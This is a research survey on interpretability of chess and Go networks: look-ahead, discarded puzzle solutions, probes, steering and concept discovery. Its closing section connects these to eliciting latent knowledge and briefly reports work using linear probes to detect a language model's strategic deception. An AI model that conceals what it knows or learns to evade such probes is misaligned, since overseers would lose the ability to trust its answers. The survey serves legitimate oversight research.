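KataGo's network seems to lack a reliable way to judge rings of stones, so its raw policy has no right answer to use. On some chess puzzles, by contrast, Leela Chess Zero's network ranks the winning move first partway through its calculation but then outputs another move. Whether this counts as unexpressed knowledge depends partly on whether the network worked out what would happen after the winning move or only matched a familiar pattern.

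### Looking ahead within one pass

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues looked for signs of calculation in a Leela policy network older and smaller than BT4 (*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, 2024). The network has 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14, and like BT4 it keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares.

The researchers count in half-moves, each one turn by one player. In a puzzle, the first half-move starts the solution, the second is the opponent's reply, and the third is the player's next move. If the network looks ahead, its choice of the first half-move should depend on information about the third.

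They began with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and discarded those that a much weaker network could solve, since simple rules of thumb might be enough for these. They also discarded the ones that Leela failed. About 22,500 remained, all with a fairly predictable reply by the opponent. To find out where the network keeps the information it needs, they used a method called activation patching:

1. Run the network on a puzzle and note the probability of the right move.
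2. Change one detail of the board, for example by adding a pawn, so that the right move no longer works. Choose a change that the weaker network hardly reacts to, because noticing its importance probably takes calculation.
3. Run the network on the changed board and save its activations.
4. Run the original puzzle again, but at one layer replace the activations of a single square with the saved ones. If the right move becomes much less likely, the network needed the information on that square.

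Jenner and colleagues measured the drop in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the right move. In layer 10, patching the square where the third half-move lands lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the unrelated square with the largest effect in each puzzle lowered them by only 0.55 on average. In later layers, patching the square where the first half-move lands had the largest effect.

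A transformer's attention heads carry information from one square to another. Each head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, one for each pair of squares. One head in layer 12 often gives a large weight to the link from the square of the third half-move to the square of the first. Setting this weight to zero lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect.

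Other heads link squares that a particular piece could move between. When the third half-move was a rook move, for instance, the researchers stopped the "rook heads" from passing information from the square where the rook would land. Blocking the heads for the relevant piece lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the longer puzzles. This suggests that the network also computes what the piece could do after it arrives.

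Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe to predict from the network's activations where the third half-move would land. Using the activations after layer 12, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a network with random weights. The activations therefore contain information about the third half-move, and the patching experiments show that the network uses it.

The evidence covers only a narrow set of positions. In 83% of these puzzles the opponent replies by capturing on the square where the first half-move landed, usually because the solution is a sacrifice. The effects were weaker in the remaining puzzles, where the single weight in layer 12 mattered less than the head's other weights combined. How much the network looks ahead in ordinary positions is unknown.

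### Longer lines and alternatives

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests to the fifth and seventh half-moves, which are the player's third and fourth moves. Patching the square of the fifth half-move affected the first move in most types of puzzle, but the size of the effect varied widely. A probe predicted the square of the seventh half-move with low accuracy, only slightly better than chance. This fits BT4's drop in accuracy on longer forced mates, although Cruz studied the older network.

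The same head in layer 12 also carried information back from the fifth half-move when the captures followed a similar pattern. It mattered most in lines ending in checkmate, while another head in the same layer mattered more in other lines. The network therefore seems to have learned a few specialised mechanisms that work at different points in a line, but better for some patterns than for others.

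To test whether the network considers more than one line, Cruz selected 609 puzzles in which Leela gave two good first moves roughly equal probabilities. Disrupting the square of the third half-move in one line often made Leela more likely to start the other line. The consequences of both lines therefore affect its choice, which is consistent with the network comparing them.

Cruz acknowledges that these tests cannot distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching. Either way, the network represents moves beyond the next one and uses them to choose its next move.

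### Reading the answer at each layer

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek used the logit lens to see which move the same network would choose at each layer. This method passes intermediate activations through the policy head. To read the move after layer 8, for example, they ran the network normally through layer 8 and made the later layers add nothing. The activations still went through the rescaling that Leela applies in every layer, because the policy head takes its input in that form.

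Some versions of the logit lens train a small converter for each layer to reproduce the final output. This version trains nothing, because such a converter would tend to hide the disagreements the researchers were looking for.

The network's preferred move changes several times in one puzzle, where the solution is a knight sacrifice that forces mate in two. The sacrifice has the highest probability after layer 6, at 27%. A queen check that loses the queen ranks first after layers 9 and 10, and a rook move ranks first after layer 12, at 52%. The sacrifice then returns to first place and finishes at 88%.

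The moves favored by the network's intermediate layers are weak. Playing the top move after layer 5 gives a rating of 993 Elo, rising to 1,082 after layer 10 and 1,670 after layer 13, compared with 2,268 for the full network. The last layer alone adds almost 600 points, so it helps play far more than it hurts it.

### Forgotten puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle "forgotten" if an earlier layer has the right answer but the output does not. The network solves 88.6% of the 10,000 puzzles that Ruoss and colleagues used. The reported results imply that about 450 of its roughly 1,140 failures are forgotten puzzles. In most of the failures, the logit lens finds no right answer at any layer.

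To get a larger sample, the researchers applied a filter similar to Jenner and colleagues' to the full set of about 900,000 puzzles. They also required the network to be able to finish the solutions it failed to start, by giving each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the right position was on the board. This produced 8,648 forgotten puzzles. The network solved another 23,601 puzzles that passed the difficulty filter.

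In these 8,648 positions:

- 87.3% of the solutions involve a sacrifice.
- 76.9% of the right moves give check, and 77.9% capture something.
- In 68.3% of cases the network plays a quiet move instead.
- 45.6% of the solutions end in checkmate, about half of them in two moves.

The filter accounts for part of this pattern, because sacrifices are hard for weak networks. But the difference also appears in the 10,000 unfiltered puzzles, where 57% of the forgotten solutions involve a sacrifice, compared with 26% for solved puzzles.

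In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the value head rates the position after the right move above the position after the network's chosen move. This doesn't mean that the two heads disagree about the same board, because at the puzzle position itself the value head gives the player only a 21.6% chance of winning, on average, with a draw the most likely result. After the right move, its estimate of a win rises to 75.6%. The value head therefore identifies most of these wins, but only when it evaluates the next position, as in a value lookup or a search.

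In forgotten puzzles, the right move tends to lose its top rank at the end of the network. Each layer uses attention to move information between squares, then processes each square separately in a feed-forward step. The right move ranks first in 44% of forgotten puzzles after layer 13. Attention in layer 14, the last layer, raises that share to 63.4%, but the feed-forward step that follows demotes the move in all of these puzzles.

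### Could the right answers be luck?

The lens produces 15 readings for each puzzle before the output, so the right answer could appear in one of them by chance. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles. A probe predicted the third half-move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. In 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles suitable for patching, disrupting the third half-move's square had an unusually large effect on the odds of the right move.

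In a stricter test, the researchers checked whether the right answer depended on this information. They took 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the right move ranked first after layer 13, then cut the single attention weight that Jenner and colleagues had identified in layer 12. The right move lost first place in 29.9% of these puzzles, compared with 5.8% when they cut the strongest other weight in the same head. When they also cut a similar link in layer 13, the figure rose to 44.4%, compared with 7.5% for the equivalent control.

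The network therefore needed look-ahead for a substantial minority of these answers, and perhaps for more, because the information can travel by other routes. But it probably found some of the right answers by recognising a familiar type of attack, and the tests do not show that it calculated every solution it discarded.

### Pushing the network away from caution

Quiet moves usually replace the forgotten sacrifices, so the late layers may have learned a general preference for safety that is right in most positions and wrong in these. To measure this, Sandmann and colleagues borrowed formulas from Stockfish 8, an older engine that scores human concepts such as king safety and threats separately. For each layer, they calculated how much its choice of move changes a concept c on average:

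Δc = Σ π(m) · [c(position after m) − c(current position)]

Here π(m) is the probability the layer assigns to move m. On 10,000 positions from computer games, the early and middle layers favoured moves that create threats or expose the opponent's king. The late layers gave more weight to protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

A shift in preferences doesn't prove that caution causes the failures. The researchers tested this by steering, which means adding a chosen pattern to the activations while the network runs:

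1. Choose a concept and a layer.
2. Calculate how a small change to the activations at that layer would alter the final policy's preference for the concept. The average over 10,000 game positions and all 64 squares gives one direction v, scaled to length 1.
3. Run the network on the puzzles, adding a multiple of v to every square's activations at that layer: h′ = h + α · (average length of h) · v. A negative α pushes against the preference.
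4. Try 12 strengths between −1.5 and 1.5. Pick the best on a random half of the 10,000 puzzles, measure the result on the other half, and average over 200 such splits.

Making the network less sensitive to the opponent's threats at layer 13 gave the best result, raising the share of solved puzzles from 88.6% to 92.4%. With α = −0.5, the network solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed, but it also lost 129 it had previously solved. The same setting recovered 71.7% of the separate set of forgotten puzzles, which were not used to choose it.

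Sandmann and colleagues also tried 50 random directions, choosing the strength in the same way. On average, these did much worse than three of the four safety-related concepts at every layer. The fourth, the player's own king safety, helped only in the last layers. The comparison used the 10,000 mixed puzzles, so it does not show how many of the 8,648 forgotten ones a random direction would recover. That number could be well above zero, because the correct move already has a median probability of 16% in the forgotten puzzles.

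A harder objection is that puzzles reward aggression, so a network that sacrifices more readily will solve more of them whether or not it had discarded the answer. Steering solved 34.4% of the failures in which no layer had found the right move, so part of the gain does seem to come from general aggression. But it solved 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles in the same collection, which suggests that it also recovered some discarded answers. The study gives no Elo rating for the steered network. When Miłosz and colleagues trained BT4 on puzzle solutions alone, its puzzle score rose but its playing strength collapsed, so steering might weaken ordinary play too.

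Another possibility is that the concepts stand in for types of move, and that steering just makes the network prefer captures and checks. Concepts that distinguish such moves well did tend to steer better, with rank correlations of about 0.4. But three of the four safety-related concepts steered clearly better than this relationship predicted.

Steering at layer 2 raised the share of solved puzzles to 92.1%, almost as much as steering at layer 13. In the forgotten puzzles that it recovered, the right move's probability stayed close to its usual values through the middle layers, and about three quarters of the gain appeared only in the last layer. Early steering therefore worked mainly by weakening the late demotion of the right move, not by helping the network find it.

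On balance, the experiments support the view that caution is a major cause of the forgotten puzzles. They don't explain how the last layer implements this caution, and Stockfish's formulas only approximate what the network represents. The causal tests cover a single network, although the researchers also found forgotten puzzles in four other Leela networks of various sizes.

### Is the training target to blame?

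Leela's policy head is trained to imitate a search, so its preference for the quiet move in these positions would be expected if the search preferred that move too. To check, Sandmann and colleagues ran the search on each puzzle with the settings that had generated the network's training data, including the random noise. The search stopped after a median of 861 visits on the forgotten puzzles.

| | Forgotten puzzles | Solved puzzles |
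|---|---|---|
| Search's visit share for the right move (mean) | 93.1% | 95.3% |
| Right move's probability after layer 13 (median) | 26.2% | 46.9% |
| Right move's probability in the output (median) | 15.9% | 79.5% |
| Training loss after layer 13 | 1.72 nats | 1.03 nats |
| Training loss of the output | 2.22 nats | 0.52 nats |

The right move received the most search visits in 99.4% of the forgotten puzzles, so training on these positions would have pushed the network towards the solution. The visit-count target's bias towards players who search therefore can't explain these failures either.

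The loss figures suggest why training did not fix the problem. The last layer adds about 0.5 nats of loss on the forgotten puzzles and removes about 0.5 on the solved ones. Training reduces the average loss over all positions, and the solved puzzles outnumber the forgotten ones by almost three to one even in this collection of difficult tactics. Sharp positions like these are probably much rarer in self-play games. A bias towards cautious moves can lower the average loss unless the network learns to recognise the exceptions, which would require examples of them.

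So the target for each position is right, but the mix of positions in training probably did little to train the network to match it here. However, the researchers ran the search with the finished network. According to Jenner and colleagues, the real training data came from searches using an earlier Leela network, which might have found fewer of these solutions.

### What the demotion costs in search

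A low probability in the policy head delays the search, as it did for move C in the worked example, but rarely prevents it from finding the right move. Sandmann and colleagues compared the normal engine with a version that takes its move probabilities from layer 13. Both versions use the full network's value head. The table shows how often each played the right first move in the forgotten puzzles:

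| Visits | Normal policy | Policy from layer 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

By interpolation, the normal engine needs about 27 visits to match the layer-13 version with 8, and about 310 to match it with 128. The last layer therefore makes the search roughly two to three and a half times longer in these positions. The comparison favours layer 13 because the sample contains only puzzles that the normal output gets wrong. On the puzzles that the normal output solves, the layer-13 version gets 76.7% right with one visit and 98.6% with eight. The last layer's contribution matters most when there is little or no search to correct the policy.

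Search works on these puzzles because the value head usually rates the position as winning after the right move. In 49 of the forgotten puzzles, the training search did not give the right move the most visits. In most of these, the value head rated the position after the solution as lost, so the search visited it rarely. These are small-scale examples of shared blind spots, even though an intermediate layer had ranked the right move first.

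### Tracing a decision in BT4

The logit lens shows when a move gains or loses support, but not which considerations are responsible. Lin and colleagues tried to trace these in BT4. They trained a sparse substitute for each attention and feed-forward step that approximates the original using a large collection of "features". Only a few features are active on any square, and many respond to a recognisable pattern, such as one of the player's own pawns or a square that an enemy rook defends. They then switched off one feature at a time and recorded how this changed later features and the probability of each move. The strongest of these effects form a map of how BT4 arrived at a move.

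They applied the method to the mate in one that BT4 misses, where White's queen captures a pawn with support from a bishop. Three features represent the bishop's control of the mating square. Cutting their links to the bishop lowered the probability of the mate from 28.8% to 23.4%, and pushing strongly against all three lowered it to 0.7%. The researchers also copied the feature for squares defended by an enemy rook onto the mating square. The probability fell to 9.3%, as it should if a rook really defended that square. BT4 was therefore using the relevant facts about the position, even though it chose another move.

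Switching off only the feature that detects the irrelevant white pawn raised the mate's probability to 90.6%, nearly as much as removing the pawn from the board did. Lin and colleagues trace the mistake to the network giving too much weight to defence. With the feature off, BT4 seems to treat White's queen as less protected and to register a threat from the enemy rook on a different square.

This explanation resembles the cautious preference in the older network, but the evidence for it is weaker. When the researchers directly changed the queen's apparent protection, the probability of the mate rose by only 3.6 percentage points, and moving the apparent rook threat lowered the probability of the competing pawn capture by 3.2. These two effects account for little of the jump to 90.6%, so most of the pawn's influence remains unexplained. The case study also doesn't show whether the mate ever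 ranked first at an earlier layer, as it would in a forgotten puzzle.

Across many positions, Lin and colleagues compared the 100 features that most influenced each of BT4's two most probable moves. On average, 7% of the features in the two sets combined appeared in both. The overlap was 1.6% when BT4 strongly favored one move and 8.4% when it had no clear favorite. Features also affected others in their own set much more than those in the other set. BT4 thus seems to assess candidate moves largely in parallel, and the information about each move gathers on the squares where it starts and ends. Such a network can compute much of the information supporting the right move even when it gives another move a higher score.

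## What probes of the weights can and cannot find

The researchers who found discarded solutions in Leela already had the answer to every puzzle, so they knew which move to look for at each layer. Someone hoping to learn from a superhuman player usually doesn't have the answers. Two studies tried to extract what AlphaZero had learned. One searched its network for concepts that chess players already use, and the other for concepts that players lack, which the researchers then tried to teach to grandmasters.

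Both studies examine activations, the numbers the network computes for a particular position. The weights are millions of unlabelled numbers that mean little until the network runs. What a probe can find therefore depends partly on which positions the investigator chooses.

### Human concepts in AlphaZero

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues treated a concept as a rule that assigns a number to each position, such as the material difference between the two sides or a yes-or-no answer to whether a player threatens mate. Many of these rules came from Stockfish 8's scoring formulas.

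For each concept they ran the network on a set of positions, saved the activations z of one layer, and fitted a linear probe. The probe predicts the concept's value c as w · z + b, where the weights w and the constant b minimize

Σ (c − w · z − b)² + λ Σ |wⱼ|

The second term pushes most of the probe's weights to zero, so the probe relies on a few activations. The researchers then measured how well it predicted the concept in new positions. They repeated this for every layer and many stages of training to map where and when each concept became readable.

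Probes could read many human concepts in the trained network, although AlphaZero trained on no human games. A probe can read simple facts about the board close to the input, while a threat of mate, which takes some working out, becomes easier to read in deeper layers. In the journal version of the paper, McGrath and colleagues report that AlphaZero's opening play developed rapidly around the same time that many of the concepts became readable.

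Concepts can also become harder to read in a network's deeper layers. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a transformer with 270 million parameters, the same size as Ruoss and colleagues' largest. Early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy in deeper layers was only 50% to 65%. A low score cannot show whether the later layers dropped the information or combined it with other information in a form that the method could not read.

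The probes were also limited to the concepts on the researchers' list. *Linkpost: Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, a short Alignment Forum post, raises the worry that this approach will be hard to extend to fuzzier domains, where nobody can write reliable formulas for the concepts. McGrath and colleagues partly addressed this limitation with non-negative matrix factorization, which splits activations into a small number of recurring patterns without using labels. Several of the patterns made sense to people, but someone still had to recognise them.

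A probe's errors can also come from its labels. When McGrath and colleagues tried to predict Stockfish's overall score, the largest errors tended to occur where a queen could be captured immediately. Stockfish's formula scores the board with the queen still on it, while the output of AlphaZero's network may already account for the capture. The probe's prediction would then differ from the label because the network's information was better.

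Finally, the study left out the tree search. It shows what the network computes in one evaluation, but the concepts that guide AlphaZero's play with search could be different.

### When the probe learns the task itself

A high score does not prove that the network computes the concept, because the probe may have learned to compute it from the board. Material is the clearest example, since the network's input marks the squares occupied by each type of piece. From that input alone, a linear probe can count the pieces, weight them 1, 3, 3, 5 and 9, and get the exact balance.

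McGrath and colleagues therefore also trained probes on the raw input. If a probe explains 95% of the variation in a concept after layer 10, but a probe on the input already explains 94%, the network has added almost nothing. If the input probe explains only 30%, the network has added the other 65 percentage points.

They also trained probes on random targets to check how much a probe could fit by chance. This check matters because a layer of AlphaZero's chess network has 8 × 8 × 256 = 16,384 activations. A linear probe trained on fewer labelled positions than that, with no penalty on its weights, can usually fit any labels perfectly, even meaningless ones.

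As another control, Jenner and colleagues tested their probe for the third half-move on a randomly initialized network. It did far worse there than on Leela, so most of its success depended on what Leela had learned.

A linear probe is less able to solve the task itself, but it misses information stored in a more complicated form. A large nonlinear probe can find such information, but given enough examples it could also learn to read ladders from the bare board, so its success would be little evidence about the network. Even a probe that passes all these controls shows only that the information is present. Testing whether the network uses the information requires changing it and seeing whether the output changes.

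### How Leela Zero reads ladders

*Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (Du, 2023) examines how Leela Zero's network handles ladders without search. In a ladder, the attacker repeatedly threatens to capture a group, and each escape leads to another threat, so the stones run diagonally across the board until the defender is trapped at the edge. The group can escape if one of the defender's stones, called a ladder breaker, already stands in the path.

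Leela Zero suits this experiment because its input contains only the positions of the stones and the player to move. KataGo's input includes ladder information, so finding it inside the network would be less interesting.

Du built 50 pairs of positions that differed in whether there was a ladder breaker. Without one, the network gave the move that continues the ladder a typical probability of 39.7%. With one, it gave the move 3.4%. (These are geometric means, because Du averaged the logarithms.) Du then replaced some activations in the position without a breaker with those from its partner, and measured

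effect = (log p after replacement − log p without breaker) / (log p with breaker − log p without breaker)

An effect of 0% means that the replaced activations make no difference, and 100% means that they account for the whole difference. Replacing a single channel, number 118, in the first five layers changed only 5 × 19 × 19 = 1,805 numbers but had an effect of 79.9%, lowering the probability of the ladder move from 39.7% to about 5.6%. The next most important channel had an effect of 15.7%.

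The judgement also forms early in the network. Each layer can pass information at most two points in any direction, so in one of Du's examples, information about the breaker needed at least four layers to reach the ladder. The judgement formed almost as soon as that was possible. Du concludes that Leela Zero judges these ladders with simple heuristics instead of playing them out internally.

Some channels seemed to simulate the ladder, but changing them did not affect the decision. Someone who looked only at the activations might have reported an internal search that the network did not use.

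Channel 118 is also misleading because it detects a stone where a ladder breaker would be, whether or not there is a ladder to break. When Du moved one stone so that there was no longer a ladder, the network's move probabilities changed completely but the channel hardly changed. A probe trained only on ladder positions could infer from the channel that a ladder works, and would then be wrong on boards without a ladder. The channel also covers only one of the four directions a ladder can run.

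Du's analysis also produced a successful prediction. Du found from the policy head's weights that the network uses the top edge of the board to store information about passing, and used this to construct a position in which the network should be unusually likely to pass. The network's probability of passing there was two to three times as high as in rotated and reflected copies of the position, which are equivalent in Go. Few people would have thought to test for this from the network's play alone.

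### New concepts for grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for chess concepts that AlphaZero uses and people do not. With no human labels for such concepts, they took their examples from AlphaZero's search. The search tree for a position contains the line of play that AlphaZero preferred as well as lines that it examined and rejected. The researchers ran the network on the positions along both and looked for a direction v in the activations such that

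v · z(chosen line, step t) > v · z(rejected line, step t), for every step t

Among the directions that separate the examples, the researchers preferred those that use few activations. Such a direction may represent something AlphaZero plays toward, such as a plan or a type of position. It may also mean nothing, since a space with thousands of dimensions has many directions that separate a few examples.

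Schut and colleagues therefore filtered the candidates in two ways. They first tested whether each concept could be taught. They trained an earlier, weaker AlphaZero network on positions that illustrate the concept, then checked whether it chose the stronger network's moves in other positions of the same kind. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then tested the rest for novelty, keeping only concepts whose directions could be reproduced better from the activations from AlphaZero's games than from those from human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so about 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates survived both filters.

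Four top grandmasters then chose moves in positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and chose moves in new positions based on the same concepts. All four matched AlphaZero's choices more often in the new positions than in the first set.

The grandmasters' improvement is encouraging but limited evidence that people can learn from such a system. The study compares each player with their own earlier score, so practice or slightly easier final positions could explain part of the improvement. The grandmasters may also have picked up AlphaZero's general style. A comparison group that studied strong AlphaZero moves chosen without regard to any concept would help separate these explanations.

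*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), the journal version, describes the new knowledge as learned from AlphaZero's internal representations. The directions did come from those representations, but the method also relies on search. The researchers used search to decide which lines were good, to reach the later positions whose activations they compared, and to produce the solutions that the grandmasters studied. The result is therefore about the network and the search together. It does not show that someone could have found the same concepts from the network's activations at the position where the search began.

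One could test this by replacing the search's lines with lines played by the raw policy and checking which concepts still pass the same filters. Concepts that disappear would depend on the search. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) also interprets a network together with its tree search, in this case Leela's.

*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) studied AlphaZero on Hex, combining probes of the network with positions designed so that the right move depends on a known concept. During training, the search discovered concepts before the network learned to encode them. This fits the training loop, in which the network learns from the search's results. Probing the network partway through training can therefore underestimate what the full system can do.

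### Telling the three kinds of missing knowledge apart

When the raw policy makes a mistake, the right answer may be encoded in the network but not reflected in its choice of move (unexpressed knowledge), found only by search (search-only knowledge), or missed by both (a shared blind spot). The table shows the expected results of three tests in each case.

| | Probe at the position, with controls | Search with the same network | Check from outside the system |
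|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpressed knowledge | finds the right answer | usually finds the right answer | confirms the answer |
| Search-only knowledge | finds no right answer | finds the right answer | confirms the answer |
| Shared blind spot | finds the network's mistaken belief | repeats the mistake | reveals the mistake |

The deciding test for unexpressed knowledge, where the network computes the right move but doesn't play it, is to read the move from the activations and then intervene on them, as the work on discarded chess solutions did. Search alone cannot identify this knowledge because it would correct the move whether or not the network had already computed the right one.

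Showing that knowledge comes only from search is harder, because a probe that fails to find the answer doesn't rule out that a better probe could find it in the same activations. If search succeeds and several well-controlled probes fail, "search-only" is the best provisional description.

A search can find knowledge that a probe misses because a search with 800 visits evaluates hundreds of positions, while a probe reads the activations for one. With 30 legal moves at each turn, there are about 27,000 possible lines after three half-moves, and the deciding fact may appear only when the network evaluates the end of one of them. In the forgotten puzzles, for example, the value head usually rated the position as winning only after the right move. A probe at that later position could read the better estimate, but the investigator would first have to know which move to try, which is what the search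 finds.

A more accurate probe of the network does not help find a shared blind spot. If the network gives a lost position a 99% chance of winning, a perfect probe of that estimate will also return 99%. A longer search may correct the mistake, but until it does, only evidence from outside the system can reveal it, such as an exact solver, a game played to its end under the rules, or an opponent trained to find errors. Another strong program is a weaker check, since several Go programs share the same weakness involving cyclic groups.

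The categories can overlap, as in the few forgotten puzzles where the search also preferred the wrong move. They also depend on the amount of search. A mistake that remains after 1,600 visits may disappear at 500,000, so any report of a blind spot should include the number of visits.

### The cyclic group under the same tests

KataGo's mistake about rings looks like a shared blind spot, but the evidence does not fully rule out that the network has knowledge it doesn't express. The channels that Wang and colleagues found in layer 26 respond to whether a ring is closed. Testing whether the network also represents the danger to the ring would require a probe that compares pairs of positions where both rings are closed but only one can still escape.

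The probe should be trained on some ring shapes and tested on others, such as the larger, oblong rings that defeated KataGo's defended networks. Otherwise it could memorise which shapes are dangerous. It should also beat a probe trained on the raw board, which might learn to count liberties itself. As a positive control, the same probe should work on a later KataGo network that handles the tested rings correctly. Without that control, failure on the vulnerable network could just mean that the probe is too weak.

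If the probe passed these checks, the next step would be to copy the activations it relies on from the hopeless position into the other one. If KataGo's estimated chance of winning then fell, that would show that the network can use the information. If the estimate did not change, the information might be present but disconnected from the value head, which would count as unexpressed knowledge. Nobody appears to have published this test. Du suggested a related test, looking for the mechanism that counts liberties and checking whether it explains the attack.

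The search test has clearer results. All ten positions that a Go expert chose from KataGo's lost games belong to the shared blind spot at 1,600 visits. KataGo solved eight of them at 500,000 visits, and those eight count as search-only knowledge, provided that no probe can find the answer in the original activations.

KataGo's evaluation of a ring of stones is simple to check from outside, by seeing whether the ring is captured. Its estimate usually drops sharply just before the capture, so the same weights can produce a correct evaluation of a doomed ring when capture is near but not when it is further off.

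### Is the knowledge in the network or in the whole system?

One can argue that the weights hold nearly everything the system has learned about good play. The search procedure is a short program that uses the rules of chess but contains no strategy, and with random weights its only useful information would come from finished games it happened to reach. BT4's raw policy already solves most puzzles, and where the older Leela network's output is wrong, an earlier layer sometimes has the solution. On this view, the remaining gap between the network alone and the network with search mostly reflects a failure to extract what the weights contain. Better probes, steering or more training should close it, and search is only one way to get more out of the network.

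The argument's weak point is its use of "hold". The weights hold the result of a search only in the sense that, together with the rules, they determine it. In that sense the rules of chess alone hold perfect play, since an exhaustive search would find it, but nobody would say that a rule book contains the best move in every position. Knowledge that takes a million further evaluations to produce is also of little use to someone who can run the network only once.

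The case for treating the network and search as one system starts from the strength lost without search. In KataGo, the gap between playing with and without search stays nearly constant during training, which shows that training does not move all of the search's benefit into a single network evaluation. Jones's results in Hex suggest that much more training can bring a raw policy up to the level of a searching player, but that training would also change the weights.

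But Hamrick and colleagues found that even search with a perfect simulator could not make up for poor value estimates, so the system's competence does not come from search alone either. In several of their tasks, the raw policy had absorbed most of what search contributed during training. How much of the competence comes from the network therefore depends on the game and the number of search visits.

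The evidence favours the joint view for most of the playing strength at issue in Go and chess, and the elicitation view for a smaller set of mistakes. Even when the older Leela network failed ordinary puzzles, the logit lens found a right answer at an earlier layer in fewer than half of the cases. A better method might raise that number. In practice, someone studying the system needs to know how much computation it takes to get an answer out and whether anyone can tell that the answer is right.

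### What a supervisor could learn

"Eliciting latent knowledge" is the problem of getting an AI system to report what it has worked out when its supervisor cannot check the answer. The Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit, described the problem in 2021. A probe trained on human labels may learn to report what the system computed or to predict what a person would have concluded. Both give the same answers wherever the labels are right, so the usual controls on probes do not show which one the probe has learned.

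Labels that do not come from people avoid part of this difficulty. *Unsupervised methods for concept discovery in AlphaZero*, a LessWrong post, connects Schut and colleagues' method with Collin Burns's argument that unsupervised ways of finding concepts should scale to superhuman systems. In AlphaZero the search supplies the labels, and on average it evaluates positions better than the people who study it. But its labels would be wrong where the search and the network share a blind spot. If KataGo's search selects a line that builds a ring of stones that will be captured, the method will treat that line as the good example, and a Go professional who learned from it would learn a losing line.

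Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tried another approach in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They fine-tuned strong language models on labels from weaker ones, as a stand-in for people supervising a system more capable than themselves. They measured success as

performance gap recovered = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75%, and the strong model trained on correct labels 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the supervisor and the strong model. Students usually did better than their supervisors but rarely recovered the whole gap. On chess puzzles, one of the three groups of tasks, they recovered little when the supervisor was much weaker. The method assumes that the strong model already represents the answer and that the supervisor's labels only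 have to indicate what to report. This makes it a reasonable way to bring out unexpressed knowledge, but gives no reason to expect answers that the model would find only by search.

In later work on language models, *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (Farquhar et al., 2023) found that unsupervised methods tended to pick out the most prominent feature in the activations, which need not be the model's knowledge. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had more success with labelled examples in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). Their probes caught 95% to 99% of a model's deceptive answers in the test sets, with the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary conversations. The researchers still judged such probes insufficient as a robust defence.

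Deception is close to unexpressed knowledge, because the model represents something that its answer conceals. The detection results do not test the other two categories, and it is a conjecture that language models have counterparts to them. The counterpart to search-only knowledge would be answers that a model reaches only by writing out long reasoning, and that no probe could read from the question alone. Shared blind spots would persist through longer reasoning, because the same model judges each step.

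A supervisor of a game system would need different tools for different gaps. Probes and interventions can recover some of what the network computes and discards. To find knowledge that exists only in the search, the supervisor has to run the search and study its tree, including the rejected lines. Shared blind spots have to be found with opponents and exact checks. A clean probe result does not rule out either of these last two gaps.

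Chess also allows a test of elicitation in which the supervisor is weaker than the system but the correct answers are known. One could train probes on Leela using only positions that a weak engine evaluates correctly, then test them on endgames that computers have solved exactly. If the probes were right more often than the controls on endgames that both the weak engine and Leela's output get wrong, they would be recovering information that neither provides.
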